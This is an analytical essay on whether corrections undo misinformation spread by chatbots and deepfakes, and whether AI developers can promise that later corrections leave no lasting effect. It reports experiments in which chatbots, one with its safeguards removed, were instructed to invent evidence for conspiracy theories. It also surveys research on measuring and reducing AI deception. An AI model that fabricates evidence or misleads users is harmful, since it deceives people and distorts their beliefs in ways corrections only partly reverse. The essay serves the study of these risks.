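Finally, a change may be path-dependent, meaning that what someone ends up believing depends on how she got there as well as on the total evidence. A Bayesian who conditionalizes only on what people reported is not path-dependent, because the same reports lead her to the same beliefs in any order. But someone who remembers her conclusions and forgets their grounds is path-dependent, and so is someone whose confidence in a claim no longer depends on her view of its source, as in Weisberg's example.

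The arguments best support this third meaning. They leave full reversal possible, but only for a person who has kept, or can reconstruct, the connection between a claim and what she concluded from it. Correcting the claim sooner might leave less time for that connection to be lost, though in the warehouse experiments an immediate correction worked no better than a later one.

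## Correcting beliefs and impressions that AI systems produced

A conversation with a chatbot leaves a complete transcript, so a correction can answer each false claim in it. People seldom have as full a record of how they came to believe something. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) gave such transcripts to a second chatbot, whose corrections left people believing a conspiracy theory less than they had at the start. Experiments with deepfakes (AI-generated videos of people doing or saying things they never did) have mostly been less encouraging.

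### Conversations about conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory and rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only people who chose a number between 25 and 75 could continue. They then typically spent five to ten minutes exchanging messages with a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. In Studies 1, 2 and 4, the chatbot's instructions allowed it to invent evidence.

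Participants who had heard the case for the theory then received a correction in two parts. First they read that the AI might have used false information, and confirmed that they had probably seen false claims. Then they had a second conversation, with a fresh copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which had the full transcript and the first chatbot's instructions and was told to rebut each false claim. Afterwards participants rated the theory a third time.

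| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | Standard GPT-4o |
| Participants | 1,092 | 814 |
| Change in belief after the case for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| Change after the correction | −19.2 | −15.4 |
| Final belief compared with the start | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| r | −0.43 | −0.27 |

The changes do not add up exactly because the first one adjusts for differences in starting belief. There was no never-told group, so these values of r use participants' starting level instead. This is a reasonable substitute because earlier experiments of this kind found almost no change in people who discussed an unrelated topic with the AI.

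In one conversation from Study 2, a participant initially gave a rating of 49 to the theory that the government sprays "chemtrails" to control behaviour. The rating rose to 99 after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence for the theory, then fell to 10 after the correction.

Study 4 had 1,272 participants and used four models, all among the most advanced at the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when instructed to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. Costello and colleagues report that corrections again reversed the effect of the misleading conversations, although their main text gives no figures. GPT-4o, which is older than all four models, delivered the corrections.

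### Why belief fell below its starting level

A negative r might mean that people overreacted to learning that the chatbot had misled them, but the correction also gave them evidence they did not have at the start. Automated fact-checking rated 91% of the theories in the first three studies as false, and someone who hears good evidence against a false theory should believe it less than before. Participants who heard only the case against their theory lowered their ratings by 12.1 points in Study 1 and 12.9 in Study 2.

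By that standard, the corrected participants still believed too much. As in the warehouse experiments, a fair baseline group needs the evidence that the correction gave, and the nearest thing here is the group that heard only the case against the theory. With that group as the baseline, r for Study 1 is

r = (−5.8 − (−12.1)) / (13.6 − (−12.1)) = 6.3 / 25.7 ≈ 0.24

and for Study 2 it is about 0.39.

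These figures are rough because the two kinds of conversation had different aims. The chatbot that argued against the theory was trying to be as persuasive as possible and could invent evidence, while the correcting chatbot only had to rebut false claims. A weaker argument, rather than continued influence, could explain the gap. Still, whether the ratings look like an overshoot or a partial correction depends on the comparison. The participants left the experiment believing less in their theory than when they arrived, but they might have believed it even less if no chatbot had argued for it.

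Study 4 also gave a correction to participants who had heard the case against their theory. Their belief in the theory stayed down, though it should have risen again if corrections simply cancelled the first chatbot's effect. Perhaps most of the arguments against the theories were true, leaving little to correct, or perhaps the invented ones kept some influence and happened to push belief in the accurate direction.

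### What the conversations do not test

All participants started out unsure. In the first study, average belief rose from about 55 before the misleading conversation to a little under 70 after it, so most people had not become convinced believers, who are the hardest to correct.

Participants had also held the false belief for only minutes before it was corrected. They rated the theory three times in one sitting, and had no chance in that time to repeat the claims to friends or act on them. No one measured their belief in the following weeks, when it may have shifted back.

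Some evidence that corrections last comes from conversations in which an AI only argues against conspiracy theories, and it is mildly reassuring. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found a large and durable reduction in belief. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results from conversations held in the days after the July 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and after the murder of Charlie Kirk. Both times, belief fell by about seven points compared with people who discussed an unrelated topic. One to two months later, participants answered questions about different events. People who had discussed the first attempt on Trump were less likely to suspect a cover-up of the second. Those who had discussed Kirk's death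 were no less suspicious about a later attack on a church, though they scored about three points lower on conspiracy beliefs in general. This evidence doesn't show how long people keep a belief that one chatbot gave them and another then corrected.

Correcting one belief may not protect people from the next falsehood. Rani and colleagues had 67 people judge news items over a month. Talking to an AI system made them about 21% more accurate right away, but their unaided accuracy on new items was about 15% lower in week four than at the start. Each unaided test had only a few new items, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

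The averages from the correction experiments also don't show how individuals responded, and an average below the starting level doesn't mean that everybody was corrected. For Study 1, the reported significance test implies that the change from the first rating to the last had a standard deviation of about 21 points. If the changes followed a bell curve, nearly four in ten participants would have ended up above their starting level, even though the average was 5.8 points below it. This estimate is rough because slider ratings don't follow a bell curve closely, and some people would probably have given a higher number the second time without talking to any chatbot.

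Other effects of the misleading conversations may have outlasted the correction. In Study 1, the chatbot that promoted a conspiracy theory also increased people's belief in conspiracy theories it had not discussed, and raised their trust in AI. Costello and colleagues measured these two effects only before the correction, so we don't know whether either persisted.

Rebutting false claims is also less useful against a chatbot that misleads people with true ones. In Study 3, instructing the chatbot to use only accurate arguments cut its effect by about two thirds, but it still raised belief by 4.6 points. Even in Study 1, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 10.7 points on average. A chatbot can mislead with true facts by leaving out context or by placing them side by side so that they seem connected. A correction would then have to explain what the facts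 don't show, which is harder than pointing out a made-up claim.

### A confession that viewers knew was fake

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, studied people who learned that a video was fake before they watched it. In the first two of three experiments, the video appeared to be secret footage of an invented local official, John Carter, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Participants then rated whether he was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes). The midpoint meant "impossible to say", which is the sensible answer for someone with no evidence.

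Before watching, some participants read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the first experiment, with 175 Americans, those who read the warning gave an average guilt rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 among people who saw a version with noise over the incriminating words.

The second experiment, with 275 people, also included viewers who saw the fake without a warning, so r can be calculated. Another group read a generic warning that deepfakes exist. Some participants saw a real recording of an actor performing the same script, with or without a warning.

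| Warning | Guilt, fake video | Guilt, real video | Thought it was a deepfake, fake video | Thought it was a deepfake, real video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Generic | 0.73 | 1.49 | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 | 1.88 | 0.97 |

With the noise-covered version as the baseline (−0.29), r for the specific warning is (0.62 + 0.29)/(2.14 + 0.29), or about 0.37, so the warning removed more than 60% of the video's influence. Many bare retractions remove less, but nearly half of the warned viewers still judged Carter guilty because of the video.

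The generic warning lowered guilt ratings almost as much (r of about 0.42), but it did not make people more likely to think the video was fake. Perhaps it made them more cautious about accusing anyone based on a video. However, with fewer than 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference between the two warnings.

Warnings also reduced the influence of the real video, so a false label can discredit genuine evidence. An official who really had confessed could take advantage of this. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore recommend avoiding generic warnings.

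The third experiment used a different story and a fully AI-generated video. A fictional vegan influencer appeared to admit that someone had seen her eating meat, and 223 people in the UK said whether they believed it. Viewers of the fake who had read the specific warning averaged 1.04, while viewers of a real version who had read no warning averaged 2.00. Every group heard the confession, so r is unknown.

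### Did viewers really believe the warning?

Distrust of the warning cannot easily explain all of this. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned viewers said the video was a deepfake, and their average guilt rating was also 0.87. In the second, 47 viewers who had read either warning thought the video was fake, and they averaged 0.43, which gives an r of about 0.30. The result resembles the older finding that test feedback influenced people who knew beforehand that it would be false.

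However, "believed the warning" may be too strong a description of these people, because Clark and Lewandowsky combined "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" when they summarized the answers. A viewer who thinks that the video may be fake can consistently think that Carter may be guilty, since a video that might be real is still some evidence against him. Viewers who were certain that it was fake would provide a stronger test.

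The task may also have confused people. Carter is a fictional character, and within the fiction the video of him is fake. People watching a film will call a character guilty without thinking that the actor committed a crime, and some participants may have judged Carter in the same way. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule this out, though no participant mentioned such a confusion in their written explanation.

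### Discrediting a witness who never spoke

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, tested whether a deepfake warning works better when viewers also have reason to distrust the person in the video. They ran two experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK. Participants read about a hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake in which a woman said she had recognized the driver as a local politician. Before watching, some read that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false".

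In the first experiment, the woman spoke with either a British or an Indian accent. Viewers found the Indian-accented witness more convincing and were less likely to think her video was fake, although Spearing and colleagues had expected prejudice to make her less convincing. Perhaps British viewers notice oddities in an artificial voice more easily when it has their own accent. The warning reduced the accusation's influence for both accents but did not eliminate it.

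In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. The warning and the attack on her character each reduced the video's influence. Together they roughly halved it (r ≈ 0.5) compared with an unflagged video of the doctor. But the warning made more difference when the witness was the doctor, the opposite of what Spearing and colleagues had predicted.

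This pattern makes sense if viewers thought the warning might be wrong. The witness's character matters only if the video is real, because otherwise she never made the accusation. Suppose a genuine accusation raises the guilt rating by 2 points if it comes from the doctor and by 1 point if it comes from the fraudster. If a warning lowers a viewer's probability that the video is real from 0.9 to 0.5, the expected increase falls from 1.8 to 1.0 points for the doctor and from 0.9 to 0.5 for the fraudster. The warning reduces the doctor's influence by twice as much because her influence was twice as large to begin with. The measured effects need not match these numbers, but a careful reasoner would show the same kind of interaction.

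The comparison group had read about the accident and a public statement by the politician, but no accusation against him. In the first experiment, Spearing and colleagues also scored participants' written summaries. A summary that did not mention him got the lowest guilt score, and one that said there were unconfirmed claims about a politician got a middle score. A warned viewer who merely reported the accusation, with proper doubt, would therefore count as partly influenced by it. The effect was still clear in the second experiment, which used only ratings, so the scoring does not explain the whole result.

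### Fact-checks and politicians' reputations

A viewer may also reject what a video shows and still think less of the person in it. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), by Hameleers, van der Meer, Tulin and Dobber, is a one-week study of voters in the United States and the Netherlands. The most detailed public description of the study is a news report, Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026).

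According to Petrova, the 2021 study had more than 3,000 participants. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, sympathizing with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an anti-immigrant speech. Viewers found both videos much less believable than genuine ones but still thought less of the politicians afterwards, especially viewers who had supported them.

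Some participants read a fact-check straight after the video. The fact-check further reduced belief in the footage but did not repair the politicians' reputations, which looks like a belief echo. By the end of the week, however, the damage had largely faded for participants in general.

The fact-check may have addressed the wrong claim. Petrova describes it as a point-by-point refutation of the statements in the videos. Refuting a speech about immigrants does little for Buma's reputation unless readers also learn that he never gave it. Viewers already doubted the footage, so it is also unclear how much of the damage depended on believing it. Some may have disliked seeing Buma in that role, as people dislike an actor who plays a villain.

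Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, reports a much better result from an experiment with 2,085 people. Fake videos implicated an innocent politician in a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice. The videos damaged attitudes, emotions and voting intentions, but a journalistic fact-check substantially reduced the damage and in some cases eliminated it. Such a scandal probably harms a politician mainly because people believe it happened, in which case a fact-check that changes the belief should remove most of the harm.

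### Why the results differ

Video may make some accusations more damaging at first without making them harder to correct, so it may not explain why the influence of deepfakes persists. In Dan's experiment, fake videos harmed the politician while text-only fakes did not, whether the videos were made with AI or ordinary editing. The fact-check still worked on the videos. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025) reports that deepfakes may not be uniquely deceptive, and Costello and colleagues changed beliefs considerably with text alone.

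Timing does not explain the results well either. According to the model-updating account, a warning before the video should work better than a correction after it. Yet in these experiments, people who were warned beforehand remained influenced, while those who received a detailed rebuttal afterwards ended up below their starting level. This does not refute the account, because the two groups differed in many other ways, but it does show that an early warning does not guarantee success.

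The difference between believing a claim and judging a person helps explain the results for the Pelosi and Buma videos, where the fact-check changed belief but not reputation. It helps less with the fake confessions, which still influenced participants on two questions of fact, whether Carter took a bribe and whether someone saw the influencer eating meat.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that their warning left a gap, because if the politician was not driving, readers don't know who was. This could explain the result for the hit-and-run story, but not for Carter's, which leaves nothing unexplained if he never took a bribe.

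The content of the correction probably matters more than any of these. A deepfake label discredits the evidence without showing whether the accusation is true, much like learning that a draw in the ball task was noise. Carter may have taken a bribe even though the confession is fake, and no further information about him exists. The correcting chatbot, by contrast, could use real evidence about chemtrails or the moon landing and answer the particular claims that had persuaded each participant. Participants also spent several minutes with the chatbot, whereas a label is a sentence or two.

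This explanation also fits Dan's result if her fact-checks established that the scandals were invented, and it fits the failure of the Dutch and American fact-checks if those mainly addressed the content of the speeches. But it rests on comparing experiments with different participants, topics and scales. A direct test would show everyone the same deepfake, then give one group a label and another group evidence that the event never happened. The label and the evidence would have the same number of words and come from the same source.

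### When a chatbot corrects itself

The correction in Costello and colleagues' experiments came from a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which in Study 2 was the same model that had misled people. That is close to a chatbot correcting itself, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. The researchers had already told participants that the first AI had probably given them false claims. The second chatbot also had the instructions telling the first one to mislead, so it did not have to discover the deception. In ordinary use, a chatbot would have to recognize its own mistake and tell the user without anyone else vouching for the correction.

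It is hard to predict how users would respond to a chatbot that admits to inventing evidence. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections tend to work better when they come from the source of the misinformation. But the admission also gives people a reason to doubt what the chatbot says next, including the correction. Participants in the conspiracy experiments were willing to learn from an AI just after finding out that an AI had misled them, so this doubt need not stop people from accepting a correction.

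Spearing and colleagues describe an earlier study in which participants read a misleading article written by an AI system. A general warning that such systems make mistakes did not reduce the article's influence by itself, but it made a later correction more effective. Together, the warning and the correction eliminated the article's influence. The warning may have made the correction easier to believe, since readers already knew how the article could have gone wrong.

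## Safety guarantees that rely on later correction

After the results with correcting chatbots, a developer might be tempted to make a promise. The system will sometimes tell people false things, but it will correct them soon enough to leave no lasting effect. Stated exactly, the promise would be:

If an AI system misleads someone, a correction within time T returns that person to where they would have been if the system had not misled them.

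Let B(t) be what a person believes at time t, and N(t) what they would have believed at t without the false claim. The guarantee requires B(t) = N(t) for every affected person at every time after the correction. N(t) can differ from the person's starting belief. For example, a reader who hears the false claim about the paint on Monday may learn on Wednesday that the warehouse had old wiring, and a correction on Friday should not remove what they learned about the wiring.

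None of the works discussed below states the guarantee in this form, but some require something like it, and some contain a model whose assumptions would make it true.

### Definitions of deception

Research on deceptive AI often defines belief by behaviour, which avoids questions about mental states. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently if it had observed the claim to be false. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses much the same test and credits it to Ward and others.

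For people, this test can be stricter than a questionnaire. Suppose an insurer says the closet was empty but still refuses to pay a claim he would have paid if he had looked in the closet himself. By this test, he still believes there was paint in the closet. But the test gives only a yes or a no, so it can't show that a belief has been partly reversed.

Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, define deception by its effects. A signal is deceptive if it gives the receiver a belief that conflicts with the signaler's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the signaler. It becomes "sustained deception" if the receiver's beliefs persistently diverge from the truth to the signaler's advantage. A quick and complete correction would prevent that, so this part of the definition comes close to describing what a correction guarantee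 rules out. Chen and colleagues treat hallucination, in which a system produces false content without gaining from it, as a separate problem, but a correction guarantee has to cover both because honest mistakes also mislead people.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to building the guarantee into a measurement. Language models played roles such as a house seller and a buyer, and the score was how much further the buyer's beliefs were from the truth at the end of the conversation than at the start, divided by the number of messages from the seller. Across 60 dialogues, this score matched human ratings of deceptiveness better than four other measures did. A model trained to keep the score low scored 77.6% lower than a standard instruction-tuned model.

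The score uses only the buyer's first and last beliefs, so it does not penalize a lie that the seller retracts in time. Suppose a house has no garage, and the buyer initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to its having one. The seller claims there is a garage, which raises the probability to 0.9, and then withdraws the claim, which returns it to 0.5. The score is 0, the same as if nobody had mentioned a garage, although the buyer may have agreed to a viewing in between. One of the other measures adds up every change in belief along the way, so it would count the lie, but it would count the correction just as heavily.

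### Models of a person who can change

A guarantee about where someone "would have been" needs a baseline. For recommender systems, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) suggests using how users' preferences would change if the recommendations were random. This baseline serves the same purpose as a control group that was never told the misinformation.

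*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories until an AI system shows him some, and then wants more. Whenever the system does nothing, Bob returns to his natural state in a single step. The example is meant to show that Bob wants the system to act differently in each state, and the paper doesn't claim that people recover this easily. But a correction guarantee proved for Bob wouldn't show that correction works, since he recovers without it.

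A more recent model, in *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), represents a person's beliefs separately from their preferences and assumes the system can't observe either directly. It limits how far a system may change someone, and one limit depends on whether the person approves of the outcome at the end. That limit would offer little protection to people who are still misled, because they may be content with the outcome.

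The need for a model of the human is clearest in research on formal verification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes systems with a quantitative guarantee that they meet a safety specification. A verifier checks the system against a world model, which should cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification. If the specification requires that nobody remain misled, the world model has to include how people respond to false claims and to corrections.

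### Labels required by law

Laws on AI-generated media rely on a related assumption, that people can disregard something if they know where it came from. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act requires anyone who deploys a system that makes deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in September 2024, includes rules on "clear, conspicuous" disclosures for AI-generated images, video and audio. Clark and Lewandowsky point out that the emphasis on transparency rests on this assumption, often tacitly.

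A duty to disclose is much weaker than the correction guarantee, because a deployer can fulfil it whatever viewers believe afterwards. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested labels on 7,579 Americans, who each saw a social media post with a misleading AI-generated image. On average, labels lowered belief in the post's main claims by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. A label saying only that the image was AI-generated lowered belief by 0.14 in the first experiment, and one that also warned that the image could mislead people lowered it by 0.34 in the second.

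Everyone in these experiments saw an image making the false claim, so r is unknown. Labels that only mentioned AI also had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post, so they may do little to stop a false claim from reaching people who never see the label.

### Undoing an action

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Researchers have long tried to stop such programs from doing things that cannot be undone, for instance by requiring them to keep the starting state within reach. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows a problem with this requirement in a toy environment where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. Once the person eats the sushi, the starting state is out of reach, so a program that must keep it within reach has an incentive to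 take the sushi away.

One can instead compare the outcome with what would have happened if the program had done nothing, but this creates a different problem. In another environment, the program earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the program had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a deviation, and after receiving its reward the program has a reason to put the vase back on the belt.

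A guarantee of later correction must specify which belief the correction should restore. If it is the person's starting belief, the system would have to undo whatever she has since learned elsewhere. If it is what she would have believed without the system, every true thing the system taught her counts as a deviation, which the system could reduce by talking her out of true beliefs. The guarantee therefore has to apply only to false claims, and somebody has to know which claims are false.

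A retraction also cannot restore a person's exact earlier state of mind, because people remember retracted claims. The same is true of anything else a system tells them. Krakovna and colleagues note that a measure based only on whether the baseline state can still be reached penalizes breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred. Applied to beliefs, such a measure would penalize a remark about the weather as heavily as a false accusation. Their alternative, relative reachability, averages the loss of access over all possible states, so larger losses count for more. Applying it to people would still require deciding which changes of mind matter.

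More recent work often makes the system responsible for recovery. *Learning to Undo* (2025) adds an explicit rollback step to a learning program and reports over 99% fewer catastrophic failures and illegal actions in two test environments. *POLAR* (2026) prepares a recovery plan before an AI agent acts, so that someone can inspect the plan before approving the action. Neither method can undo a change in a reader's beliefs.

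Two recent classifications of agents' actions differ on messages to people. Zhai, Li and Wang's *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes actions that an agent can reverse exactly from those it can only compensate for. It puts a mistaken email in the second group, with a correction as the compensation. Waghmare and Sufi's *Can You Undo It?* (2026) puts deliberately sending content to outsiders in the most irreversible of five classes, even if the sender can delete the message. It counts a restoration as exact only if no outside party has seen the change or acted on it.

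Under all of the schemes, a correction doesn't undo an email, but they differ on whether it is good enough. The evidence on continued influence supports the stricter classification when the recipient's beliefs matter, at least until someone has measured how much the email still influences the recipient after the correction.

Zhai and colleagues also point out that an agent's context can always be cut back to an earlier point, which makes its errors much easier to erase than a reader's. But an agent that erases a mistake may also lose its record of what it told people. Their algorithm sensibly carries out the compensating actions before it cuts the context, but for mistakes discovered later, the developer needs a separate record.

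### Six premises

The guarantee holds only if all of the following are true:

1. Somebody detects the error.
2. The correction reaches everyone affected, including people who heard the claim second-hand.
3. They believe the correction and remember it.
4. Their belief returns to the never-told level.
5. Their conclusions and attitudes follow.
6. Nobody has done anything irrevocable in the meantime.

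If each of the six premises held for 90% of people, independently of the others, all six would hold for 53%. The true figure could be higher because the failures overlap, since someone who rejects a correction will probably also keep the conclusions.

A developer may have to wait for complaints before detecting an error in ordinary use. People complain about claims they doubt, so developers may be least likely to find the most convincing errors.

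A company can write to its users but usually not to the friends they have told. Suppose every user tells one other person, who is equally convinced. A correction that reaches 80% of users then reaches only 40% of the people affected, unless users pass it on. Some evidence suggests that false claims from a chatbot spread less than this. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts, and found that conversations promoting a conspiracy theory had little effect on what they wrote, while conversations against the theory had a large positive effect. Mock posts are a poor measure of what people tell their families, but people may be more willing to believe such a claim than to repeat it.

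In experiments, people usually remember a correction but don't always believe it. Those who do believe it can later return to the original belief. This belief regression matters here because the guarantee covers all later times. Values of r range from below 0 to around 1, depending on the claim and the correction. Belief echoes suggest that a correction can change a belief without fully changing the attitudes that the misinformation produced.

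A deadline for corrections mainly helps by reducing the chance that people will act irrevocably on misinformation or repeat it to others. Correcting sooner may do little to change the belief in the short run, since immediate corrections had no advantage in the warehouse experiments. But a buyer who signs a contract an hour after hearing about the garage gains little from a correction the next day.

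### How much is left on average

Suppose that a false claim moves belief by D points and that a correction reaches a share q of the people affected. The people it misses keep all D points, and those it reaches keep r × D on average. The average leftover is therefore

(1 − q) × D + q × r × D = D(1 − q(1 − r))

If D is 10, q is 0.8 and r is 0.3, the leftover is 4.4 points. People the correction missed account for 2 of these points, and people it reached account for the other 2.4. Even if the correction reached everyone, 3 points would remain.

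| Share reached (q) | Leftover if r = 0 | Leftover if r = 0.3 | Leftover if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 4.4 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

Undetected errors reduce q further. If the developer detects 80% of errors and then reaches 80% of the people affected by those errors, q is 0.64 and the leftover is about 5.5 points when r is 0.3. If the developer detects every error but users pass the claim on as in the earlier example, q is 0.4 and the leftover is 7.2 points.

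The formula assumes that the claim shifted belief equally in the people the correction reached and the people it missed. A guarantee would require a minimum for q and maximums for D and r, but experiments mostly provide averages with wide margins of error. If the correction reached 95% of people, r would have to be about 0.05 or less for a developer to promise a leftover of at most 1 point. Some corrections of conspiracy theories and of claims about a person have achieved this on average, but the bare retraction in the warehouse story fell far short.

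The average leftover can also be exactly 0 when nobody is where they would have been. This happens with a q of 0.8 and an r of −0.25, which is close to the −0.27 in one of the conspiracy experiments. A fifth of the people are still 10 points too high and the others are 2.5 points too low, so people are off by 4 points on average.

The initial effect also varies between people. In Study 1 by Costello and colleagues, 7% of the participants who heard the case for their theory moved at least 40 points towards it, about three times the average change. A guarantee about the average change might not protect people like them.

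When a claim is false, overshooting brings people closer to the truth because they believe the claim less, and this would count as an improvement on the score used by Abdulhai and colleagues. But overshooting can do harm when the false claim exaggerates something real. Suppose a chatbot says that a drug damages the liver in one patient in ten, when the true figure is one in a thousand. A patient who overreacts to the correction may conclude that the drug carries no risk and skip her blood tests. A useful guarantee would therefore limit how far each person's belief can end up from the target in either direction.

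### How the model of the human decides the proof

A verifier can't test every correction on every user, so any proof depends on a model of how people respond. For example, the earlier reader's probability for careless storage rose from 0.2 to 0.69, and the reader then learned that the source never looked in the closet. A safety specification might allow a leftover increase of at most 0.05.

| Assumed reader | Final belief | Leftover | r | Meets the specification |
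|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian who fully believes the retraction | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Bayesian who gives it a 5% chance of being false | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.08 | Yes |
| Reader with the same doubt who gives it half its proper weight | 0.46 | 0.26 | about 0.5 | No |

Participants in the ball task gave retractions roughly half their proper weight. The correction is the same in all three rows, so a developer can prove the system either safe or unsafe depending on which reader they choose.

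The listener model in Abdulhai and colleagues would make the proof even easier. It assumes a naive listener who takes any stated fact to be true with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small. A false claim then has a likelihood ratio of (1 − ε)/ε, and its retraction has a ratio of ε/(1 − ε). Their product is 1, so belief always returns exactly to its starting point. The paper's scores do not depend on this result, because they come from asking a language model what the listener believes. But a proof that corrections work would be circular if it used the naive listener, because the model already assumes that a retraction fully cancels the claim.

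A verifier could instead assume the worst case. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends that the world model overestimate the relevant effects where feasible. But if the model allows for people who ignore corrections altogether, r is 1 for them, and the verifier can approve only systems that never mislead them. A less strict standard would require good data on how people change their minds.

Current predictions of belief change are not accurate enough to support a safety guarantee. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) tested language models' predictions on 1,035 interactions between people and AI systems. The predictions had a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.5 with the actual changes, so they accounted for roughly 9% to 25% of the variation, and they were systematically miscalibrated. The manipulative tactics that existing frameworks detected did not correlate with how much people's beliefs changed.

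Better prediction would help but would not be enough. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish a world model's safety, because errors in observation, planning or feedback can still lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for learned models that researchers can also analyse formally, and points to work where such a model's error can be measured. A verifier would have to add this error to the predicted leftover. If a model of the reader could be wrong by 0.1, even a predicted leftover of 0 would not meet a limit of 0.05.

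### Replies in defence of the guarantee

A defender of these guarantees can point out that a chatbot is much better placed than a newspaper to correct its errors. Its developer may know which users heard a false claim, and the chatbot can contact them and rebut everything it got wrong. In the conspiracy experiments, detailed rebuttals of this kind left people believing the conspiracy less than they did at the start, so both q and r might be far better than older research suggests.

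This is a good argument for building such a correction system. It is weaker evidence that corrections will reach the people who were misled, because every misled participant in those experiments was due to receive the correction in the same session. Someone who gets a message three weeks later may not open it, and may have repeated the false claim to others in the meantime.

The developer could also correct people more than once. If each correction left 30% of the remaining effect, two would leave 9%. If both reached the same 80% of people, a 10-point average effect would fall to 2.7 points, compared with 4.4 after one correction. But the people who still believe a claim after one correction are probably the ones least persuaded by corrections.

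Another reply is that complete reversal is the wrong standard. If a reader has good reason to doubt a correction, some remaining belief is rational, and a system that removed it would be manipulating her. This is a fair objection to always aiming for the level of belief she would have had if she had never been told the claim. The target could instead be what a careful reader ought to believe, but that depends on how much trust the correction deserves. A company that corrects its own product has an incentive to overestimate that trust.

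### Weaker guarantees

A developer could promise to limit the misinformation's remaining influence instead of eliminating it. For example, a correction might have to reach 90% of affected users within two days. Of the users it reaches, no more than one in twenty could still hold a belief over 5 points from where it would be if they had never been told the false claim. Kanwal and Tran propose similar limits, under which a system may follow a policy only if a measure of harm stays below a set tolerance. One of their measures adds up harm over the whole interaction. Applied to false beliefs, it would count the time someone spends misled, which a comparison of their first and last beliefs leaves out.

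Such a promise would still need testing on people, with a comparison group that was never told the misinformation. It could also be too strict. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* acknowledges that any list of safe changes is unlikely to be complete, so the method will penalize some harmless systems.

Another option is to delay irreversible actions until a correction has had time to arrive. Zhai and colleagues recommend arranging work so that irreversible steps come later. In the default setting described by Waghmare and Sufi, software asks for approval before an agent takes any action outside the two most reversible classes. They replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see when different rules would have triggered a request for approval. A rule that also tracked what the agent had read would have triggered one before the harmful action in all 29 attacks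 that they could link to a particular action, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on reading and writing.

The better rule needed 1,904 approvals over 1,209 harmless runs, only nine more than the other rule. It caught 11 more attacks, all because it treated web browsing as a possible leak, but a replay can't show whether a person would have refused to approve them. If the agent has misled the person who approves its actions, she may well approve a harmful one. A waiting period gives her a chance to find out she was misled before the action goes ahead. But software can only delay the agent's own actions, such as a payment, and she can still act on the misleading claim herself.

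The most direct option is to limit what a system may assert, which makes D smaller. Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments when making the case for a conspiracy theory. The share of its claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, or from about three per conversation to fewer than one, and its effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6.

If corrections reach 80% of users (q = 0.8) and leave 30% of the effect in those users (r = 0.3), the unrestricted chatbot would still have an average effect of 5.2 points, more than the restricted one has without any correction. Corrections as effective as those in the experiment would bring the unrestricted chatbot's average effect close to 0, but the fifth of users they missed would still be 11.9 points too high.

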